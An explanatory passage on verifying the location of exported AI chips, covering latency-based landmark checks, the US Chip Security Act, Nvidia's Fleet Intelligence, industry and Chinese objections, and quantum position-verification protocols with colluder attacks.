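IAPS illustrates the scheme with a company in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time is 4.665 ms. Light travels through fibre at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. If the company had resold the chip to a data centre in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 ms and the distance limit 4,848 km, which would call for further investigation.

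The favourable result in Tokyo depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel about 1,400 km in 4.665 ms, enough to cover the roughly 1,360 km between Osaka and Shanghai. IAPS suggests switching to the vacuum speed if fast private links become a serious concern, but its experiments with real ping times suggest that the test might then fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example.

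### Ruling out Hainan and Fuzhou

A landmark can exclude a place at distance D if the whole round trip takes less than 2D/c. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,980 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore in under 13.2 ms excludes Hainan. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 km from Taipei, so excluding it from a landmark in Taipei requires a reply in under 1.67 ms. That limit is too loose to exclude the whole coast, because the island of Pingtan is only about 180 km from Taipei and requires a reply in under 1.2 ms.

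At the speed of light in fibre, the limits would be 19.4 ms for Hainan and 2.4 ms for Fuzhou. A reply that arrives between the vacuum and fibre limits for a place rules out that place only if the owner has no link faster than fibre. A chain of microwave towers across the sea between Hainan and Singapore seems implausible, but a signal relayed by one satellite at an altitude of 550 km, halfway between the two, could make the round trip in about 15.6 ms. The verifier should therefore use the vacuum limit of 13.2 ms, which is practical in Singapore. If 60 km of cable connect an honest chip to the landmark, the signal spends 0.6 ms in the cable, leaving 12.6 ms for everything else. In Taipei, the same cable leaves only about 1.1 ms.

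Moving the Taipei landmark farther from China doesn't help. Each extra 10 km adds 0.067 ms to the time limit, but the honest chip's signal needs another 0.098 ms for the round trip through fibre. A landmark works best as near as possible to the chips it checks.

Signing takes up part of the remaining time. If the verifier does not subtract the signing time, each millisecond of it loosens the distance bound by 150 km. The table shows the effect for the honest chip with 60 km of cable.

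| Signing time | Added to the distance bound | Time left in Singapore | Time left in Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | 12.5 ms | 1.0 ms |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 11.6 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 7.6 ms | None: the chip fails |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 2.6 ms | None: the chip fails |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 as successful, but gives no signing time, error rate or number of chips. The scheme looks workable in Singapore if a chip takes less than about 12 ms to sign, but without a measured signing time, it is unclear whether the scheme would work in Taipei.

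The operator could measure the fastest signing time for each chip model by testing a chip next to a landmark. If that time is 4.5 ms and the verifier subtracts it, an honest chip in Taipei that signs in 5 ms has about 0.6 ms left for network equipment. But if an owner later finds a way to sign in 4 ms, a chip in Fuzhou could pass the check using a link close to the speed of light in a vacuum. The allowance therefore has to stay correct for as long as the chips are in use, through every firmware update.

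### How many landmarks, and what they cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that at most several dozen landmarks would cover the world. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each, because they are mostly far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. By a tentative calculation, each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty would then cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, which roughly fits IAPS's overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

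Other estimates are higher. According to Transformer, IAPS puts the requirement at 100 to 500 servers near major data centres, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is still small compared with the value of the trade the servers would help monitor. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that a single operation sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

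Rented servers could reduce the cost. The H100 demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. But IAPS advises against placing landmarks in data centres that send traffic through a private backbone network, since this can add delay. The extra delay matters little in Singapore but could use up the whole margin in Taipei.

None of these figures includes the cost of investigators, which is also harder to budget for than the servers. AI Frontiers describes the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, as sorely underfunded.

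### What a pass and a failure show

Passing the test shows that some device holding the chip's key is within the calculated distance of the landmark. If the key has ever left the chip, the chip itself may be somewhere else.

The impossibility theorem matters less here because this test needs only one distance bound, whereas colluding provers who surround a claimed position defeat a combination of several. They cannot answer without the chip's key, but if they have a copy, they can pass with a single device near the landmark. When the test is used to rule out a country, its security therefore depends almost entirely on how well the chip's hardware protects the key.

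A failed check is much weaker evidence than a passed one, because a chip that is where its owner claims can still have a very slow connection. IAPS gives an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A smuggled chip in China can't pass by delaying its replies, but the delay makes it look like a chip in its declared location with a bad connection.

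Sheng and colleagues found a 5% rate of false rejections with a limit of 1,000 km. At that rate, testing 100,000 correctly located GPUs would produce 5,000 false alarms. The chips in a data centre usually share the same route to the landmark. If that route is indirect, they will tend to fail together however often the verifier repeats the test, and a whole data centre of correctly located chips might come under suspicion. A failed test therefore justifies an inspection but not a penalty.

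An on-site inspector can resolve most of the uncertainty that timing leaves. The inspector can disconnect the building from outside networks and ask each chip to sign a fresh number, which ensures that the signatures come from inside, and can then open the racks to see what produced them. Checking a sample is often enough. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a random selection of 60 from the owner's list will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

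### Chips that stay silent and chips for rent

Latency measurements can locate a chip only if it replies. A chip in a crate, in a repair shop or in a data centre without an Internet connection does not reply, and neither does a smuggled chip whose new owner has blocked the landmarks. IAPS proposes that owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that an unreported failure to reply becomes suspicious. This makes the registry essential, because a missing reply can be detected only if the chip is already registered.

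A chip can be anywhere between checks. With weekly checks, an owner could in principle use a chip in China for most of the week and fly it back for the next check, but nobody would do that with thousands of chips installed in racks. In practice, a diverted chip would permanently stop responding to checks.

One response that IAPS discusses is region locking, in which a chip that cannot verify its location shuts down or loses some of its performance. A smuggler who kept a chip from responding would then lose computing power as well as attract suspicion. An honest owner with a broken connection would face the same loss, and IAPS recommends such enforcement only after thorough testing of the system.

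Remote use is a separate problem. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Singapore over the Internet, and the chips will pass every location test because they are in Singapore. The IAPS scheme doesn't cover this. The US Department of Commerce addressed it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. It also requires licences for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. To enforce the part on remote use, officials have to know who the customers are, which they can't learn from a timed reply.

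### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The original text, in Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips, using feasible and appropriate techniques, but didn't prescribe a particular one.

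The bill has since become more flexible. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee defines a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that it includes periodic on-site audits and certifications by a US company as well as pings from a landmark server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

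Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the March text. Within one year of enactment, the Secretary must require every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred abroad to have a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether it has been illegally diverted. A second rule, also due within a year, must require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, with reasonable time for checks and repairs. This would cover chips that don't respond as well as chips that respond too slowly. The Secretary must also assess stronger mechanisms within two years and may require them within two more. A June 2026 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps the one-year deadline and the requirement for reliable verification.

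Under this text, the Department of Commerce could satisfy the law without timing any replies. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects to relying on audits because the bill calls them "periodic" but does not require them to be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for an inspection. Rehman also points out that the deadlines add up. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

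By November 2026 the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them in the final package on 3 December, and that the three bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the coming requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring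 mechanism", which again leaves the choice to the Department of Commerce.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence mainly for managing data centres, but the system also reports where chips are. Nvidia (2026) made it generally available in May. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on temperature, power use, faults and configuration to an Nvidia cloud service, which also checks the integrity of the chips' firmware. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it does.

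Nvidia is gradually making Fleet Intelligence compulsory. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to those who fail to comply.

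The figure of 100,000 is smaller than the number of GPUs in Nvidia's own cloud alone, which the company puts in the hundreds of thousands. By one estimate AI Frontiers cites, smugglers brought about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. The requirement falls on established cloud companies with continuing business to protect. An IAPS researcher told Transformer that smugglers more often work through a shell company that imports chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company never has to install the agent.

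An owner who installs Fleet Intelligence might still be able to falsify its location reports. Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia's software estimates location from telemetry and network delay. If the agent itself measures the delay, the owner can falsify the result as easily as a GPS position. Obtaining a distance bound would require a landmark that times signed replies. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said how it will verify locations during audits, or when the requirement takes effect. It also says the system includes cryptographic attestation only for the two most recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Reports from the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, would therefore lack that attestation.

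### Objections from industry and from Beijing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, but insisted that the company had never knowingly diverted them. He blamed the supply chain, where the culprit may be a customer's customer's customer. *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) reports that he called it difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where the chips end up.

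Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling. A few weeks earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". Senator Elizabeth Warren replied in her opening statement that some of those chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after its attempts to inspect some shipments were obstructed. Whatever the investigators find, a count made on one visit cannot show where the chips were a month later.

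The industry objects to compulsory tracking partly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia now sells its own tracking as a compliance tool, so it can hardly argue that tracking is impossible. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because one demonstration with no published error rates is weak evidence for a requirement on every advanced chip sold abroad.

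The commercial objection is that customers will buy elsewhere. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman compares the three bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But US controls already limit what Nvidia may sell in China, so these sales are weak evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would react to a location check. Supporters expect the check to help exports there. According to the July 2025 draft, it would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries because officials would have less reason to fear diversion.

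China's government objects on trade and security grounds. In July 2026 it denounced the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, after the Chip Security Act appeared, Chinese authorities had questioned whether Nvidia's chips were safe to use. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors (hidden access) or "kill switches" (ways to disable a chip remotely), and that neither would be a good idea.

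The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the bill rules these out. It quotes a clause that nobody may read the text as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A timed signature also reveals only that the chip is within some distance of the landmark, and nothing about the data or programs on it. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a GPU either.

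Still, a foreign buyer has reason to be suspicious. The buyer has to open a firewall to servers chosen by an American company or agency and install firmware that the same company can later update. Some proponents of location checks, including IAPS, have openly discussed throttling or disabling chips that fail. The clause means only that this law doesn't require such a function, and Congress could pass another law that does. A buyer might accept the scheme more readily if outsiders could inspect the firmware and each update needed the owner's consent, but requiring consent would also let a smuggler refuse updates.

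### Smugglers and states

Supporters usually answer technical objections by saying that the scheme has to deter smugglers and need not withstand a determined state. IAPS compares it with a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it, and divides adversaries into three classes. The first spends little on cheating and greatly fears discovery. The second will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid being caught. The third, which includes hostile states and their intelligence agencies, has large resources and doesn't mind being caught. IAPS expects location checks to deter the first class and probably the second, but only to raise costs for the third.

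A limit calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum is a good answer to complaints about imperfect physics, because a smuggler cannot beat it by renting a private fibre to shorten delays. IAPS estimates that such a fibre from Gdansk to Kaliningrad would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. To pass the test from China, the smuggler would have to extract a key from every chip, which is far harder than relabelling boxes.

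Latency checks are a weaker deterrent against smugglers who don't try to pass them. A shell company that intends to vanish doesn't care about its reputation, so it has a reason to cooperate only until the chips have crossed the border, and then it stops answering. A shipment can contain as many as 10,000 GPUs, and if they all stop responding a week after delivery, they are already lost. The scheme can deter this only through people who remain within reach, such as the distributor, the landlord of the data centre and the next buyer in the same network. Suppose a distributor supplies such companies with 1,000 chips a month. If nobody reacts for a year, the smugglers get twelve batches, however accurate the landmarks are. If officials or Nvidia halt the distributor's deliveries as soon as a batch stops responding, the smugglers may get only one or two.

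Following up quickly therefore probably matters more than having precise clocks, and the bill leaves much of the follow-up to an understaffed agency. Political will may also vary. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that the strategy makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. Since then, the Trump administration has allowed case-by-case sales of H200 chips to China, although Nvidia has stopped making them, and Congress has moved towards stricter controls.

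Deterrence is also a weak argument when the chips' owner is a state. If two governments agreed to limit their AI computing and each had to show where its chips were, either government would have the resources to extract keys from thousands of chips, and might consider the advantage worth the risk of exposure. IAPS puts treaty verification in its third class, which it says requires provably secure hardware or software.

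## How quantum challenges stop colluders from copying

The attack in the impossibility theorem works because colluders can copy every challenge. Quantum position verification encodes part of the challenge in a qubit, which nobody can copy. The prover needs no secret key.

### Why nobody can copy a qubit

A sender can encode a bit in the polarisation of a photon, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. In one code, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In another, the 45-degree diagonal means 0 and the 135-degree diagonal means 1. Physicists call each pair of perpendicular directions a basis.

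A receiver who measures in the sender's basis always gets the right bit, but one who measures in the other basis gets a random bit and destroys the original polarisation, so the receiver cannot try again. In general, a measurement gives a particular result with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the photon's polarisation and the direction representing that result.

Could a receiver copy the photon first and measure the copies in both bases? Write |0⟩ for a horizontal photon and |1⟩ for a vertical one. A photon on the 45-degree diagonal is an equal combination of the two, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Suppose a machine copies horizontal and vertical photons perfectly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine turns a combination of inputs into the same combination of outputs. From the diagonal photon it therefore makes

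(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

whereas two diagonal photons would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

By the no-cloning theorem, a machine that perfectly copies photons polarised in one basis must fail on photons polarised in the other. Given one of those, it produces an entangled pair, two photons that give matching results when measured although neither has a definite polarisation of its own. This limit applies only to unknown polarisations, since anyone who knows the basis can read the bit and prepare as many new photons as they like.

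### From quantum tagging to a proof

Buhrman and colleagues credit Adrian Kent with the first quantum schemes for position verification, in 2002, under the name "quantum tagging". A patent on one scheme, which Kent and three colleagues filed for HP Labs, followed in 2006. Kent, Munro and Spiller published the first academic paper on the schemes in 2010. Robert Malaney independently proposed similar schemes that year and claimed they were secure, but gave no rigorous analysis. Kent, Munro and Spiller showed that colluders who share entangled photons can break Malaney's schemes and several of their own.

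Buhrman and colleagues then proved that colluders with enough pre-shared entanglement can defeat any quantum protocol, but that a very simple protocol is secure against colluders with none.

### One photon and two bases

In this example of the simple protocol, verifiers A and B are 300 km apart, and the prover claims to be halfway between them, at 150 km.

1. A and B secretly agree on a random bit and a random basis.
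2. At time 0, A sends a photon that carries the bit in that basis, and B sends the name of the basis. Both reach the 150 km mark at 0.5 ms.
3. The prover measures the photon in the named basis and immediately sends the bit to both verifiers.
4. The verifiers check that they both receive the right bit by 1.0 ms.

Suppose colluder C is again at 100 km and colluder D at 200 km. At 0.333 ms, C has the photon and D knows the basis. C can keep the photon until D's message arrives at 0.667 ms and read the bit in time to answer A, or forward the photon to D, who can read the bit in time to answer B. C cannot do both, so the colluder without the photon must guess to meet its deadline, and is right half the time.

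C can avoid the delay by measuring immediately and sending D the result, an ordinary bit that both can use. But C does not yet know the basis, and if it guesses, it gets the right bit with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

It can do better by measuring at an angle between the two bases, along 22.5 and 112.5 degrees. The two polarisations that mean 0 are both 22.5 degrees from the first direction, and the two that mean 1 are both 22.5 degrees from the second. Whichever basis A used, C gets the right bit with probability

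cos²(π/8) = 1/2 + 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.854.

Colluders who share no entanglement beforehand can succeed with a probability of at most 0.854. *A Monogamy-of-Entanglement Game With Applications to Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Tomamichel, Fehr and colleagues, 2012) proves this by turning the protocol into a guessing game. A makes an entangled pair instead of preparing a photon with a known polarisation, then sends one photon and measures the other later. The change makes no difference to anyone else, but C and D must now both predict A's result from whatever they hold. A colluder whose photon is fully entangled with A's can predict the result perfectly once it knows the basis. However, entanglement is "monogamous", so the other colluder then holds nothing linked to A's photon and has to guess. The best compromise reaches the 0.854 limit without storing any photons.

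Buhrman and colleagues had earlier derived a weaker limit of about 0.89, and Tomamichel and colleagues credit Christandl and Schuch with first proving the exact value for one photon. The main result of Tomamichel and colleagues is that when many photons are sent at once, colluders gain nothing by measuring them jointly. The probability of getting all n bits right is therefore at most 0.854ⁿ. For 100 photons, this limit is about one in 7.5 million. Reducing it to 2⁻⁶⁴ takes 281 photons.

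If the verifiers send the photons one after another, the colluders must also start every round without entanglement, so they may not create an entangled pair in one round and save it for the next. Buhrman and colleagues concede that this model may be somewhat unrealistic, and treat it as a first step towards protocols that withstand a limited amount of entanglement.

Real photons and detectors also produce errors, so the verifiers have to accept some wrong answers. Suppose they run 1,000 rounds and tolerate 100 errors. An honest prover that gets 5% of its bits wrong almost never exceeds the limit. Colluders without entanglement make about 146 errors and stay within the limit less than once in 10,000 attempts. The honest error rate has to be below 14.6% for the verifiers to distinguish an honest prover from colluders, however many rounds they run.

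### Hiding the basis in two strings

Colluders who share a single entangled pair beforehand can break the two-basis protocol. To make cheating harder, A sends a random string x along with the photon, B sends a random string y, and a public function f(x, y), whose value is 0 or 1, determines the basis. Kent, Munro and Spiller had already considered this kind of extension. The honest prover computes f, measures one photon and answers as before. C sees x early and D sees y early, but neither can work out the basis before 0.667 ms.

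Longer strings make the honest prover's task only slightly harder, because ordinary bits are easy to handle. Escolà-Farràs and Speelman (2022), in *Single-qubit loss-tolerant quantum position verification protocol secure against entangled attackers*, prove that with strings of length n, for nearly every function f, the protocol withstands colluders who each start with up to n/2 − 5 qubits.

The strings also solve a problem with optical fibre. Photons take about 0.734 ms to travel 150 km through fibre, so A has to send its photon 0.234 ms before B sends the basis. In the simpler protocol, this lets a single device cheat if a relay takes the photon out of the fibre near A and sends it through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. A device at 185 km then receives the photon and the basis early enough to answer both verifiers on time, although it is 35 km from the claimed position.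 If photons travelled even more slowly in the fibre, the device could be anywhere between the claimed position and B.

When the basis depends on both x and y, a faster path for the photon is no longer enough for colluders to cheat. A device at 185 km doesn't receive x until 0.617 ms, so its answer can't reach A before 1.233 ms. Only the strings need to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, by radio for example. The photon can travel as slowly as the network requires. Escolà-Farràs and Speelman's proof covers this case.

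### Sending the photon back

In another version, called qubit routing, the prover sends the photon on unmeasured, to A if f(x, y) is 0 and to B if it is 1. The verifier that receives the photon measures it in the original basis and checks the bit. The prover needs a fast optical switch but no photon detector.

C cannot know where to send the photon until y arrives at 0.667 ms. If C waits until then and the destination is B, the photon gets there at 1.333 ms, a third of a millisecond late. If C has already passed the photon to D, it is equally late whenever the destination is A. The colluders could send a substitute on time, but they cannot make a perfect copy of the photon.

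Slow fibre is a problem again here because the verifiers time the photon's return. If the photon returns through 150 km of fibre, they have to extend the deadline by 0.234 ms, which lets a cheater who sends signals through the air be up to 35 km from the claimed position. The photon is also more likely to be lost, because it makes two journeys instead of one.

### Lost photons as an excuse

Ordinary long-distance fibre absorbs about half the photons every 15 km, so only about one in 1,000 survives 150 km. The honest prover has to report each round in which the photon is lost, and the verifiers have to ignore those rounds or they would reject everybody.

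Colluders can avoid errors by falsely reporting lost photons. C guesses a basis, measures the photon immediately, and sends D both the guess and the result. By 0.667 ms both colluders know the true basis. If the guess was right, they both report the measured bit. Otherwise, they both report that no photon arrived. This lets them answer half the rounds without ever making an error.

C can stand next to A and catch nearly every photon, even if few would reach the claimed position. If the honest prover receives half the photons or fewer, the colluders can match its reports exactly by claiming extra losses. The soundness error is then 1, and more rounds don't reduce it. The attack needs no entanglement or photon storage, and it works just as well when f(x, y) determines the basis.

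If the honest prover receives more than half the photons, the colluders must answer some rounds in which they are unsure. Escolà-Farràs and Speelman show that the best strategy without entanglement is a random mixture of measuring at 22.5 degrees and guessing the basis. For an honest prover that receives a share η of the photons, the colluders' lowest error rate among the rounds they answer is

0.146 × (2 − 1/η).

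| Photons the honest prover detects | Colluders' lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 13.0% |
| 75% | 9.8% |
| 60% | 4.9% |
| 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% or fewer | 0% |

The honest prover must make fewer errors than this. At 75%, a prover with a 5% error rate can still be distinguished from colluders, but at 60% it cannot. Detectors also miss photons, so the first column includes losses in the prover's equipment as well as in the fibre.

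### More bases

One remedy is to use more bases. With m equally likely bases, colluders guess the right one only 1/m of the time, so if they answer only after correct guesses, they answer a smaller share of rounds. A third basis can use circular polarisation, in which the electric field rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, and further bases can use elliptical polarisations between linear and circular.

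Escolà-Farràs and Speelman calculated what share of photons must arrive for their security proof to work with two, three and five bases. The table converts these shares into lengths of fibre, assuming a perfect detector.

| Bases | Rounds answered by guessing | Photons the proof requires | Longest fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | More than 50.9% | 15 km |
| 3 | 33% | More than 36% | 22 km |
| 5 | 20% | More than 34% | 23 km |

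A smaller safety margin in the proof would bring the requirement for five bases closer to 20%. But even a perfect proof couldn't lower the requirement below 1/m, where m is the number of bases, so each doubling of m adds at most 15 km of fibre. To reach 150 km, the verifiers would need about 1,000 bases.

*Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* (Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that makes many bases easier to use. The verifier prepares only six polarisations, two in each of three bases, while the prover measures in any of m bases. The guessing attack becomes harder as m increases, regardless of how many polarisations the verifier uses. A distant prover can therefore use more bases than a nearby one without the verifier changing its equipment. Because the verifier and prover often use different bases, even a perfect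 prover sometimes gets a different bit from the one sent, so the verifiers check how strongly the results are correlated instead of counting errors.

Kon and colleagues also found that the earlier security proof relies on implicit assumptions about the colluders, such as that they do not share an unlimited list of random bits and that how often they report a loss does not depend on x and y. Real colluders can agree on random bits beforehand, as they do in the classical attack, and can claim losses whenever they choose. When Kon and colleagues removed these assumptions, the protocol tolerated significantly less loss. The proven distances in the table are therefore too optimistic for fully general colluders.

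*Towards practical and error-robust quantum position verification* (2021) presents a protocol that remains secure at any loss rate if the colluders have no entanglement. However, Escolà-Farràs and Speelman point out that protocols of this kind need photons that travel at full speed, and they cite a proof that these protocols cannot withstand much entanglement.

### Announcing the photon before the basis is known

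The guessing attack works because the colluders can wait to report a loss until they know whether they guessed correctly. *Making Existing Quantum Position Verification Protocols Secure Against Arbitrary Transmission Loss* (Allerstorfer, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023) adds an announcement to the f(x, y) protocol so that the prover must report a loss sooner.

1. A sends the photon so that it arrives at the claimed position slightly before x and y.
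2. The prover immediately tells both verifiers whether the photon has arrived. If it hasn't, they discard the round.
3. If it has, the prover stores the photon until x and y arrive, measures it in the basis f(x, y) and sends the bit to both verifiers.
4. If the prover loses the photon after announcing it, it reports that loss separately.

Suppose the photon arrives 1 microsecond early, at 0.499 ms. The announcement must reach A by 0.999 ms, so C, at 100 km, has to send it by 0.6657 ms. But y doesn't reach C until 0.6667 ms, so C must announce the photon at least 1 microsecond before it can learn the basis.

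The colluders gain nothing by agreeing beforehand to announce a photon in, say, one round out of 1,000 to match the honest prover, because they choose those rounds without knowing the basis. If they let the choice depend on x or y, their announcements would sometimes disagree, because C sees only x in time and D sees only y. A single disagreement makes the verifiers abort.

Allerstorfer and colleagues turn this into a proof. If the two announcements almost always agree, then C's announcement determines D's, so D's decision can barely have disturbed the photons they hold. The same holds with the roles reversed. The colluders are therefore left with nearly the same quantum state after announcing, whatever the strings are, and do hardly better than they would against the original protocol. Only losses after the announcement, inside the prover's laboratory, still matter.

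For example, if one photon in 1,000 reaches the prover but the prover detects 90% of those it announces, the 90% row in the table of error rates applies. Colluders without entanglement would then have an error rate of about 13%, apart from a small correction that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If the prover didn't announce photons, the colluders would make no errors.

The theorem applies only if the original protocol stays secure with slow photons, because the photon arrives before the strings. The version with f(x, y) meets this condition, but the one in which B names the basis does not. The prover's answers must also be ordinary bits, so the theorem doesn't cover qubit routing. Because the new version's security depends on the original's, the assumptions that Kon and colleagues criticise still affect how much loss the laboratory can tolerate.

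The correction shrinks slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the seventh root of the number of announced rounds, so halving it takes about 128 times as many. Allerstorfer and colleagues estimate that a convincing test needs about a billion rounds, or 10 seconds at 100 million rounds per second. But their theorem includes only rounds in which the prover announces that a photon arrived. If one photon in 1,000 arrives, collecting a billion of these rounds at the same speed takes nearly three hours.

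The prover must detect that a photon has arrived without destroying its polarisation. Physicists have demonstrated detectors that do this, but Allerstorfer and colleagues regard them as a long-term solution. For now, they suggest that the prover make its own entangled pair and measure one photon of the pair jointly with the incoming photon. Certain results show that the photon has arrived and transfer its polarisation to the other photon of the pair, a process called teleportation. That photon then circulates in a short delay loop until x and y arrive. Teleportation may change the bit, but the prover can predict the change and correct it after the measurement. If the joint measurement is inconclusive, the prover announces that no photon arrived, which does not weaken the security.

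False alarms are more dangerous. If one photon in 1,000 arrives, and the equipment also registers a photon in one of every 1,000 empty rounds, about half of the announcements are false and leave the prover with nothing to measure. If the prover reports these rounds as losses in the laboratory, colluders can use the guessing attack again.

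## What entanglement gives back to the colluders

Colluders cannot copy a photon, but if they share entangled pairs beforehand, they can use quantum teleportation to transfer its polarisation to a distant photon. Each transfer uses one entangled pair and two ordinary bits. This lets the colluders break the two-basis protocol completely.

### One entangled pair against two bases

The sender and the receiver each hold one photon of an entangled pair. To transfer the polarisation of a third photon, the sender measures that photon together with its half of the pair, and gets one of four results at random. The measurement destroys the original polarisation, so teleportation does not copy it. The receiver's photon now has that polarisation, apart from a change that depends on the sender's result.

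| Sender's result | Bit coded as horizontal or vertical | Bit coded as diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | Flipped | Unchanged |
| 3 | Unchanged | Flipped |
| 4 | Flipped | Flipped |

The receiver learns nothing from its photon until it has the sender's result, so teleportation cannot carry information faster than light. But none of the changes that teleportation can make to the photon moves it from one basis to the other. Kent, Munro and Spiller saw that a colluder can therefore measure the photon first and correct the bit afterwards, as Buhrman and colleagues recount.

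In the example with verifiers 300 km apart, colluder C is at 100 km and colluder D is at 200 km. They share one entangled pair before the protocol starts.

1. At 0.333 ms, A's photon reaches C. C immediately measures it jointly with its half of the pair.
2. At the same moment, the name of the basis reaches D. D measures its own half in that basis without waiting for C.
3. C sends D the result of its joint measurement, and D sends C the basis and the bit it measured. Both messages arrive at 0.667 ms.
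4. Both colluders look up whether to flip D's bit, and send the corrected bit to the nearer verifier. It arrives at 1.0 ms, exactly on time.

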